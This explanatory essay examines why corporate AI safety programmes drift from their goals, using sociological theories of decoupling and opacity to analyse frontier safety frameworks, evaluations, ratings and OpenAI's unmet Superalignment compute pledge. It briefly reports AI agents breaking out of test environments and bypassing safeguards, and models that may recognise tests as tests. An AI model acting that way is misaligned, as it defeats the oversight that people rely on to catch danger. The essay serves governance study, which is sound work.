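# Why corporate AI safety programmes drift from their stated goals

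## What drift means and how it can be recognised

A corporate AI safety programme is the set of teams, policies, tests, reports and sign-offs that a company says it uses to manage the dangers of its AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company policy for managing these dangers in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers now build on these policies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, a law on the most capable or "frontier" models, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and that the law has inspired similar frameworks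 in New York and Illinois.

It therefore matters a good deal whether the work inside a programme still serves the company's stated purpose for it. Sociologists have asked the same question about government offices, charities and manufacturers since at least 1940, and have found that an organisation full of sincere people who follow its rules can still fail to achieve what the rules were for.

### What a programme contains

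At the larger developers, research teams study how to make models behave as intended and how to notice when they do not. Testers measure what a new model can do before the company releases it. A frontier safety framework, a published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, connects the test results to decisions. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In an earlier comparison, METR (2025) looked for four components in such frameworks: capability thresholds (levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards), protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), limits on use, and conditions for halting a release.

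On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Under the framework, this classification requires OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

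Some companies also write risk reports, in which they assess the danger their models pose and give their reasons for proceeding. Anthropic has committed to one every three to six months. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company then lists ways it could be wrong, for instance that models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes.

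Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who signs off, and some risk reports also need the approval of its board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards to the leadership, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The leadership can overrule the group, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove that power.

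### Drift, and the example of a weapon test

A programme's stated goal is the outcome the company says the programme exists to achieve, such as keeping catastrophic risk low. Drift is a lasting movement of effort away from that goal, whether or not anyone decided on it, so a team that loses one month to a product launch has not drifted. Effort here means hours, money, attention and authority, which an observer with enough access could track without judging anyone's sincerity.

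A hypothetical company's goal is to keep its model from helping anyone make a mass-casualty weapon. Its policy requires staff to ask the model a fixed set of questions about dangerous biology before each release. If the model scores above a set threshold, the company does not release it until safeguards are in place.

Suppose the staff skip the test because the release is a small update, the specialist is on leave, and the last version passed easily. Nobody has lied, but the company has a policy that its staff don't carry out. Sociologists call this policy-practice decoupling. An inspector with access to the records could find it in an afternoon by looking for a release date with no test result beside it.

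Now suppose the staff run the test every time, exactly as written, and the model passes. The questions come from textbooks, but a person trying to build a weapon would need weeks of patient help with laboratory steps that keep failing. The test doesn't cover that kind of help, so the score is a poor measure of real danger. This is means-ends decoupling, in which a company carries out a policy but the policy doesn't bring about the outcome it was meant for. Stricter enforcement would not fix this, as it would a skipped test, because the staff are already following the policy.

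Both faults can last for years under opacity, which means that practices, causes and results are hard to observe or measure. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) applies this idea to environmental and labour standards. In the invented company, outsiders cannot see whether anyone ran the test, nobody knows how much help a given score means for a weapon-maker, and attacks are too rare to count.

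Something close to the second problem has occurred in a real test. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. Because METR said all this openly, the episode is not a case of decoupling, though it would have become one if somebody had recorded the result as a pass without mentioning these limits.

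Opacity has also been documented, in a case where it had two sources. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Disclosure would remove the opacity caused by this secrecy. But much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible readings, and both METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together, so disclosure would not resolve that uncertainty.

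### From Merton to the two kinds of decoupling

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the basic process in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). A large organisation needs reliable conduct, so it trains its officials to be devoted to the rules, and it instils more devotion than the work needs as a safety margin. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake and stop seeing them as means to a purpose. They apply the rules even in cases the rule-writers never imagined. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

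His example was Bernt Balchen, Admiral Byrd's pilot on the flight over the South Pole. Balchen, a Norwegian, applied for American citizenship, but officials refused him because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica as a member of the American expedition, on a ship under the American flag.

Merton argued from cases like this one and from other writers' observations, without systematic data. His officials also expected jobs for life and promotion by seniority, and he thought these rewards strengthened their attachment to rules. This part of his account applies poorly to AI companies, which rewrite their rules quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. Merton also observed that people inside seldom notice the problem as long as the rules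 keep their meaning for them. That observation does not depend on job security or promotion, and it applies as much to a safety tester who is proud of a well-run test as to a clerk.

For decades, later sociologists mostly studied policies that organisations adopt but do not carry out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished this gap between policy and practice from the gap between means and ends, and argued that scholars had overlooked the second although it was more common and more consequential. They reasoned that demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies require, even when nobody can tell whether the required activity works. As a result, they expected internal structures to grow more complex, reform to continue without end, and resources often to flow away from core goals.

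That argument rests on a review of research, not a count of cases, but the later literature is at least consistent with it. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, narrowed 219 articles to 60 and found that the two gaps occur under different conditions. Policies go unimplemented where evaluation, monitoring and sanctions are lacking. Policies are implemented but fail to serve their purpose where organisations make a serious effort and spend real money, but the link between the activity and the outcome stays unclear. If the pattern holds for AI, laws like SB 53 should make skipped tests rarer, and poor tests will account for a larger share of failures.

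Checking documents, or even compliance, therefore cannot rule out drift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. This is a careful way to learn what each company has committed to, but a company could earn a top grade and still skip a test or run a useless one. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues more generally that scholars of corporate responsibility have to move from asking whether companies carry out their activities to asking how those activities affect the world.

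### Four other explanations

A skipped test, a poor test or a weakened promise does not prove drift. At least four other explanations fit the same visible facts, and each would leave different evidence.

Outsiders usually explain a programme's failure to pursue its stated goal as deliberate deception. If they are right, the programme is there for show and has not drifted, because its leaders never aimed at the goal. The best evidence on how to tell deception from drift comes from *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which compared how far 17 multinational companies, in matched pairs and triads, carried out their social responsibility policies. It drew on 359 interviews with executives and outside parties. Three companies fitted an "evasive" pattern. Outsiders had trouble seeing their practices, managers thought of responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk,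 and the unit in charge sat in communications or corporate relations. Another three fitted an "emergent" pattern, with no plan to deceive. Their managers disagreed about what the policy meant, outside groups wanted incompatible things, and local units acted independently. This happened even where concealment was hard. At one company, visitors to its Chinese factories had learned things that headquarters did not know.

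The study covers only six companies, and it examines whether firms carried out their policies, not whether the policies worked, so it offers little evidence about poor tests. It does suggest how to tell drift from deception. If a company is deceiving the public, its leaders should write one thing to each other and another to the public, and its practice should improve only where inspectors can look. If it is drifting, its private memos should be as confident as its public ones, and the people in charge should be surprised when somebody shows them the gap between policy and practice. Opacity alone does not show whether a company has carried out its policy, since two of the food companies in the study could hide their practices equally well but only one carried out its policy.

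Sometimes a company drops a safeguard because it has learned that the safeguard didn't work. The invented company would be right to scrap its textbook questions for that reason. This kind of learning helps a company pursue the same goal more effectively. Evidence of the safeguard's failure should predate the decision to drop it, and the replacement should catch something the old test missed. Some revisions should also add expense or delay. If every revision makes the next release easier, drift is the more likely explanation. Constant revision alone is not evidence of learning, since Bromley and Powell list endless reform among the symptoms of means-ends decoupling.

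Competitive pressure is harder to separate from drift because it can also cause drift. Where it is the rival explanation, the company knowingly gives up a safeguard that it would keep if its competitors kept theirs. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 for dropping its commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, agree that the problem is real. By their account, the company will now adopt stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, so the explanation can be tested. If either condition is met and the measures stay the same, competition would no longer explain the company's failure to strengthen them. Competitive pressure should also have the most effect on safeguards that delay a release or weaken a product. Decay in parts of a programme that cause no delay, such as a question set nobody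 has updated, looks more like drift.

Another possible explanation is a lack of resources. In this case, the staff skipped the weapon test because there were two of them to cover eleven releases. Wijen writes mainly about opacity but notes a lack of material resources as a separate barrier to compliance. When resources are short, there is a known backlog, and staff ask for help and name the work they cannot do. The clearest way to tell a shortage from drift is to add money. A team that was short of resources will do the neglected work, while a team that has drifted will spend the money on more of what it was already doing, such as hiring people to write reports while its testers fall behind.

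A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to tell drift from honest disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold when doing so triggers burdensome measures, as Anthropic itself had argued about its older policy, so the disagreement could be a sign of drift. Deception is a poor explanation, since Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and much non-public data. Honest disagreement over ambiguous evidence explains the dispute about as well as drift does. OpenAI went against the same incentive when it placed Astra at the Critical level, and in *Pacing model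 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* it presents its new safeguards as guiding the pace of development. If outsiders could confirm a delay, that would count as a sign that the company's effort was following the risk.

### Why catastrophic risk is a hard case

In most industries an observer could detect drift by looking at results. An airline whose maintenance programme has drifted will eventually have more incidents than its rivals. The catastrophes that AI safety programmes are meant to prevent have not happened, so an observer cannot tell whether a company has prevented one or has just been lucky.

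Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a safety programme is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe each year is 1 in 1,000 under a sound programme and 1 in 100 under a hollow one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, under the sound programme and 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, under the hollow one. The ratio between them is about 1.05, so five such years should raise an observer's odds that the programme is sound by only about 5%, even though the hollow programme is ten times as dangerous. Raising the odds by a factor of 20 on this evidence alone would take about 330 years.

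Lesser incidents provide some evidence, but they show much more about containment and security than about whether a test for weapons capabilities works. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The past is also a weak guide because the models keep changing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that frameworks must prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. OpenAI wants developers to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that these are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at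 each level of capability.

A company may be right that its models pose little risk even if its safety programme has done little to reduce that risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or alignment training. Safety that depends on limited capabilities decreases as models improve, whatever the programme does.

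So an observer has to judge a company by its conduct, above all by how it responds to bad results. In the invented company, the observer would need to find out what score would have stopped a release, whether a score has ever stopped one, and whether anyone has tried the test on a model that experts already know is dangerous.

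## Why companies adopt safety policies they only partly carry out

A company benefits from publishing a safety policy even before its staff have done any of the work the policy describes. Customers, recruits and lawmakers can see that the company has responded to their worries, but few of them can check whether it follows through.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations that do very different work end up with such similar offices, job titles and procedures. They argued that outsiders share beliefs about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a system of cost accounting. They called these beliefs myths because people accept them as rational without checking whether the structures work in the case at hand. An organisation that builds the expected structure wins approval, which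 brings it money and protects it from blame when something goes wrong. Symbolic adoption means taking on a policy to win this approval, with little effect on daily work.

The structure costs money, its general rules fit particular cases badly, and different outsiders make conflicting demands. Meyer and Rowan argued that managers usually keep the structure, because abolishing it would lose them approval, but let the core work go on much as before, because reorganising it around the structure would reduce output. To keep the two from conflicting, managers state goals vaguely, leave the details to professionals and avoid close inspection. For example, a hospital run this way reports how many patients it treated but says little about how many got better.

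A company can carry out only part of a safety policy without anyone lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith and so see no reason to check. This plausibly happens in a company where many people joined because they worry about AI, and where asking to see the test logs could sound like an accusation. But the 1977 essay is a theory with illustrations, and it gives little help in predicting which organisations will carry out their policies.

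Before frontier safety frameworks existed, AI companies had already adopted policies they only partly carried out. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 20 firms had published principles, guidelines or policies for responsible AI by 2019. One of Google's principles was "Be socially beneficial", which is too vague for an engineer to turn into a task. Some companies added training or ethics committees, but others published little beyond abstract commitments.

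### From one company's policy to a legal requirement

Frontier safety frameworks were more specific than these principles, and they spread quickly. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), described three pressures that make organisations in the same field become more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same ideas and carry them between employers. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy more when they were less certain how to achieve their goals, which makes AI safety a strong candidate for copying.

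The first pressure on companies to adopt safety policies was normative. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one that September. The White House had already secured voluntary commitments from seven companies in July, and before its November summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. Outsiders had begun to treat the lack of a framework as a defect. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, scored the companies' answers, it gave Google DeepMind 75% overall but took off marks because the company was still preparing its policy on scaling up capabilities.

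OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Coercive pressure also grew in May 2024, when sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs the month of the deadline, but no government could punish a company for missing it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, lists six companies that did not keep the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu.

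Most of these companies had a framework before frameworks had legal force. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York's RAISE Act became law in December. All three build on the companies' frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The European code goes further on one point of content. It calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

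The three pressures overlapped, as DiMaggio and Powell had warned they would, and frameworks may also have spread because they were a good idea. The parts that companies copied give some evidence of why the frameworks spread. In METR's comparison, all twelve frameworks contain safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, eight contain conditions for halting development, and only seven include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. The parts that could interrupt the main business, directly or through a test result, spread less widely. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this, but the differences are small, and a few companies, such as Cohere, focused on a narrower set of risks from the start.

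Once a law demands a structure, companies also influence what the law comes to mean. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed this in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), using a survey of 346 American organisations. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without saying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written rules, which were visible signs of compliance but left managers much of their freedom over whom to hire. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues found that federal judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

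Frontier AI companies wrote their safety frameworks first, and legislators then adopted the form. A regulator who enforces SB 53 measures a company against a document that the company drafted and can revise. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal obligations, and SaferAI chose to rate the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two.

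### What companies promised and what they did

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing power needed to train and run models). Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Six anonymous sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) agreed that the team never received anything close to that amount. It got a share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more chips. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* in 2026 put the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

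The promise was so vague that the size of the shortfall is hard to state. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years with most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The promise also covered only a share of the computing power the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year (an invented rate), 20% of the 2023 amount would have been under 7% of the total after one year and under 1% after three. Growth could also make the shortfall smaller than it appears. If the reported 1 to 2% was a share of a total that had tripled by mid-2024, it came to 3 to 6% of the 2023 amount, which is still less than a third of what OpenAI had promised.

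OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. After Jan Leike, the team's departing co-leader, wrote that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company also said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. OpenAI and its leaders did not dispute the figures in any of these statements, and Tech Brew gives no reply from OpenAI to the *New Yorker*'s estimate. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started but not about the shortfall, so the shortfall is well supported, though the exact percentage is less so.

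In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

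Which promises the companies kept is more revealing than their average score. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which is also a way of advertising them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or real authority. Eleven companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights. (The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, and the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Fourteen companies scored 100% on watermarking, which marks audio and images as made by AI, but only eight of the sixteen made models that produce audio or images, so several got full marks because they had nothing to watermark.

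A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public proof, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero for it. Scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. The scores also don't measure whether companies kept promises outside the list. OpenAI scored highest even though the evidence ran to the end of the year in which it closed the Superalignment team, because the White House commitments did not mention computing power.

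SaferAI rated the companies' safety frameworks on their text alone. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices. A more useful comparison is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on every criterion, which is three times the median. The frameworks were weakest on unforeseen risks, and none scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of danger that were not already on its list. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

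SaferAI acknowledges that a company may not carry out a well-written framework. It cites xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. There are other reasons to treat SaferAI's ratings with caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and its score for Anthropic applies to a May 2025 version that has since been replaced. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% where SaferAI gave it 21%, mostly because the two measured different things.

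The newest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. They chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the averaged grades, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical. The institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

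The table shows the three ratings for five companies. The columns use different scales, so comparisons are mainly useful within a column or between the two sets of letter grades.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Text of framework, 2025 | Safety frameworks grade, 2026 | Existential safety grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | D+ |
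| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | F |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D | F |

All five companies have a better grade for their frameworks than for existential safety, the category closest to the stated goal of preventing catastrophe. The two grades would probably be closer if the frameworks did most of what the companies say they are for, although the experts may have graded existential safety more strictly because it is the harder subject.

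### Faking it or muddling through

A study of 17 multinationals by Crilly and colleagues offers a way to test the charge that these companies never meant what they said. It separated firms that evaded their policies from firms that muddled through. Every company in the sample had adopted the visible parts of social responsibility, such as an ethics code and a published report. Sixteen had also joined the United Nations Global Compact, whose members agree to a set of principles and check their own compliance. An outsider could infer almost nothing from membership about whether a company in the sample carried out its policy, since the only one that had not joined was among the best at doing so.

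Managers in the evasive companies disagreed about what the company owed society. Agreement could make up for weak outside scrutiny. One bank could easily have concealed its practices, but it carried out its policy because its managers shared a view of their responsibilities. Not everyone in the evasive companies was cynical. A compliance executive at a mining company wanted colleagues to take safety more seriously, but said that such concerns were "out of scope" because the bottom line was strictly financial.

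Where companies muddled through, conflicting demands from outside left local managers to decide what the policy meant. At one technology company, a regional head withdrew from a project with an education ministry, saying it lacked local acceptance. By the study's own measure, the two patterns account for a little over half of the failure to implement policies, so it must also happen in other ways.

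Frontier AI companies face the outside conditions for both patterns. Outsiders cannot see most of their safety work, and the people pressing them want incompatible things, from a pause to faster releases. Which pattern a company follows should therefore depend on what happens inside it. The Superalignment case has elements of each. OpenAI never defined the pledge properly, and the team lost its most influential supporter when Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, fell out with Altman. Those facts suggest muddle. But senior executives turned down the team's requests for chips while the public promise still stood, and no outsider could see the budget. Muddle is a weaker explanation for those refusals than for the pledge's vague wording.

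The people who made the promise in July 2023 may have meant it and later preferred to spend the chips on something else. Schiff and colleagues recommend treating a company as a set of competing coalitions with mixed motives, which fits the reported facts better than a single plan to deceive. But this charitable reading gives no reason to rely on the next pledge of the same kind, because even a sincere pledge is weak if it depends on which coalition wins the quarterly budget.

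### Telling a symbolic office from a working one

Motives are hard to establish, so some philosophers have proposed leaving them out of the definition of ethics washing. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it. They argue that a company's ethics office is more than a symbol only if it has power over what other parts of the company do.

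They borrow their account of power from organisation theory. An office has power if it meets three conditions, each to at least some degree:

- It copes with uncertainties that matter to the organisation, for example by influencing decisions about models whose effects nobody can fully predict.
- The organisation can't easily replace it, because its members have knowledge or skills that are hard to find elsewhere.
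- It is central, in that other units' work depends on it and removing it would cause serious disruption.

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in March 2019, is their example of failure. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's research teams were free to ignore. After nine days of controversy over who was on it, Google dissolved the council, which none of its research depended on.

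Superalignment would probably count as hard to replace, since few people had its members' expertise. It does poorly on centrality, because OpenAI closed it and went on releasing models. But a group studying how to control systems that do not exist yet may do valuable work for years without anyone else in the company depending on it, and these criteria would wrongly class it as symbolic. They could also class an office as substantive because it has a real veto, even if it uses that veto mainly to protect the company's reputation or to enforce a test that measures the wrong thing.

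The criteria work better when applied to a particular decision, by asking whose work stops if the safety staff object and who has to agree before it starts again. Outsiders can't answer these questions about Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of its executives.

### Whether symbols become real

Defenders of voluntary policies reply that companies often begin to carry out policies that at first existed only on paper. The people hired to run a policy tend to believe in it, and outsiders quote it back at the company. Kahn's report had force because OpenAI had named a number, which gave journalists something to measure that a promise only to take safety seriously would not have.

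Crilly and colleagues found one company that fits this reply. A bank they call CAPITAL adopted its policy in 2004, well after the others in the sample, and had a mediocre record when they interviewed its managers. Later ratings suggested that it had improved. This may be partly because its managers already gave business opportunities almost as much weight as reducing risk, which managers at the evasive companies did not. One bank is weak evidence that this happens often, but it shows that a poor record two or three years after adoption can improve, and most frontier safety frameworks are newer than that.

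The frameworks have become more substantial in some ways. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, and Google DeepMind's now covers models that manipulate people and models used only inside the company. SB 53 lets regulators punish a company that doesn't follow its own framework. But over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

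Both trends make sense if companies respond to what outsiders can check and enforce. A law that fines a company for breaking its own framework gives staff a strong reason to carry out the framework, and gives lawyers an equally strong reason to leave out anything the company might not want to do.

Many of the equal opportunity offices Edelman studied became permanent and won the acceptance of the courts, but neither fact shows that the employers had begun to hire more fairly. A safety team could likewise gain a budget and a legal mandate, follow every written procedure, and still run a test that would miss the danger.

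## Why following the rules can still miss the goal

Wijen, a management scholar in Rotterdam, argues that when nobody understands a problem well, stricter rules and more frequent inspections can take people further from the purpose of the rules. Rule-makers usually turn to these measures when they suspect that people are ignoring the rules. The argument concerns voluntary sustainability standards, under which a farm or factory agrees to follow social and environmental rules and may then use a label such as Fairtrade's. A shopper cannot tell from a banana how the grower treated the pickers, so the label is useful only if growers follow the rules and the rules help the pickers.

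### How securing compliance can defeat the purpose

Wijen attributes opacity to three sources. Causal complexity means that many causes act on one another and their effects feed back, so nobody can tell which action produced which result. Practice multiplicity means that people do the same job in many ways, often because their circumstances differ. Behavioural invisibility means that outsiders can't see what people do. An honest grower who learns by trial and error can't tell which change helped, and one who copies a neighbour may copy the wrong one. A dishonest grower can take the label without changing anything.

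Standard-setters have a remedy for each difficulty. They write concrete rules that apply to everyone, to direct attention to what matters. For example, Fairtrade's rules for hired labour name child labour, forced labour, collective bargaining and safety at work. Standard-setters deter cheating by offering rewards such as higher prices, backed by inspections and the threat of withdrawing the label. The Fair Labor Association, which certifies clothing and shoe producers, sends auditors unannounced. Standard-setters also teach a uniform set of "best practices" to growers who don't know how to comply, and this uniformity makes inspection easier. Wijen's first proposition is that the more opaque a field is, the less likely people are to comply in earnest without concrete and uniform rules, strong incentives and training in best practices.

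The second proposition is that a standard built around compliance is less likely to achieve its goal the more opaque the field is. Concrete rules narrow people's attention to the problems those rules cover, and solving one of those problems can create another elsewhere. Uniform rules also don't adjust to circumstances, so a fixed fishing quota can fail because fish populations move. People who know a better local solution have little reason to try it, and sometimes the rules forbid it.

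Many standards ban child labour outright, and an inspector can check such a rule fairly easily by looking for children at work. But a poor family that complies earns less and may no longer be able to pay for school. The ban then leaves the family poorer and the children out of school, although Fairtrade's stated mission includes helping producers to combat poverty. Small farmers described this risk to the Forum of African Investigative Reporters, a group of journalists. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and oblige the employer to provide schooling. This rule might do more for the children, but it is easier to cheat on, because an inspector would have to find out how many hours a child worked last month and whether the lessons were any good.

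Together, the two propositions imply a trade-off in which closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between means and ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 farms comply with a strict ban, and children are better off on 40% of those. Only 50 farms comply with a flexible rule, but children are better off on 70% of them. The ban then helps children on 36 farms and the flexible rule on 35, a difference of one farm despite the ban's much higher compliance rate. Compliance rates are therefore a poor basis for choosing between rules. Strict rules can still be the better choice, because if children were better off on 60% of the farms that complied with the ban, it would help children on 54 farms.

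Wijen offers a theory with examples, and the farmers' testimony is about a risk to school attendance, not a measured fall. Some studies of sustainability standards find improvement, while others find little, none or even harm. Wijen thinks opacity may explain these mixed results, but cheating would also produce them. The argument applies only where opacity is high. In a less opaque field such as athletics, strict doping tests need not get in the way of fair competition. Wijen believes designers can reduce the trade-off, for instance by getting people to care about the goal itself, but cannot remove it in a highly opaque field.

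### How well the argument fits AI safety

AI safety is a good example of causal complexity, since nobody knows how much a given test score should change estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Solving one problem could also create another. For example, a strict rule about public releases might lead a company to keep a risky model for internal use, where the rule doesn't apply.

Practice multiplicity applies less well to AI. Fairtrade has to write rules for growers with different soils, incomes and customs, while only a dozen or so AI companies have safety frameworks, and METR found many of the same parts in all of them. A regulator could get to know each company individually. In AI, change over time matters more than differences between companies. Wijen allows for this, warning that today's solution may be out of date tomorrow, and a fixed set of questions about biology probably goes out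 of date faster than a rule about safety at work.

Plantations are hard to watch because they are remote and numerous. Outsiders also see little of what AI companies do, but that is because the companies keep it secret. There are few AI companies, and they could show an evaluator much of what they now withhold, as Anthropic partly did for METR. Behavioural invisibility should therefore be easier to reduce in AI than in farming.

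Wijen's account omits the rarity of the outcome, a source of opacity that matters a great deal in AI. With enough effort, an inspector could measure farm incomes and school attendance, but could not count the catastrophes an AI company's work had prevented.

The theory also assumes that one party writes the rules and another follows them, but laws such as SB 53 hold AI companies to frameworks they wrote themselves. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to follow rules that are often vague and differ from one company to another. By Wijen's reasoning, the vague parts encourage symbolic compliance, while staff carry out the precise parts, such as a fixed test, and may keep doing so after the test stops being useful. Strong incentives can also discourage candour, as Anthropic argued about its older policy.

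### Evidence from a charity, the police and 80 strategic plans

Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, describe an international development charity whose staff followed a policy too closely. When donors began to ask whether charities managed aid money effectively, the head office in Britain had the whole organisation count the people its projects reached. This number soon influenced which projects the charity's Asia office chose. The office had been effective at small pilot projects that suited local conditions, but it began repeating existing projects to gain what outside consultants called a "few thousand additional beneficiaries". It also avoided campaigning for policy change, because the beneficiaries are hard to count and the effects take years to appear.

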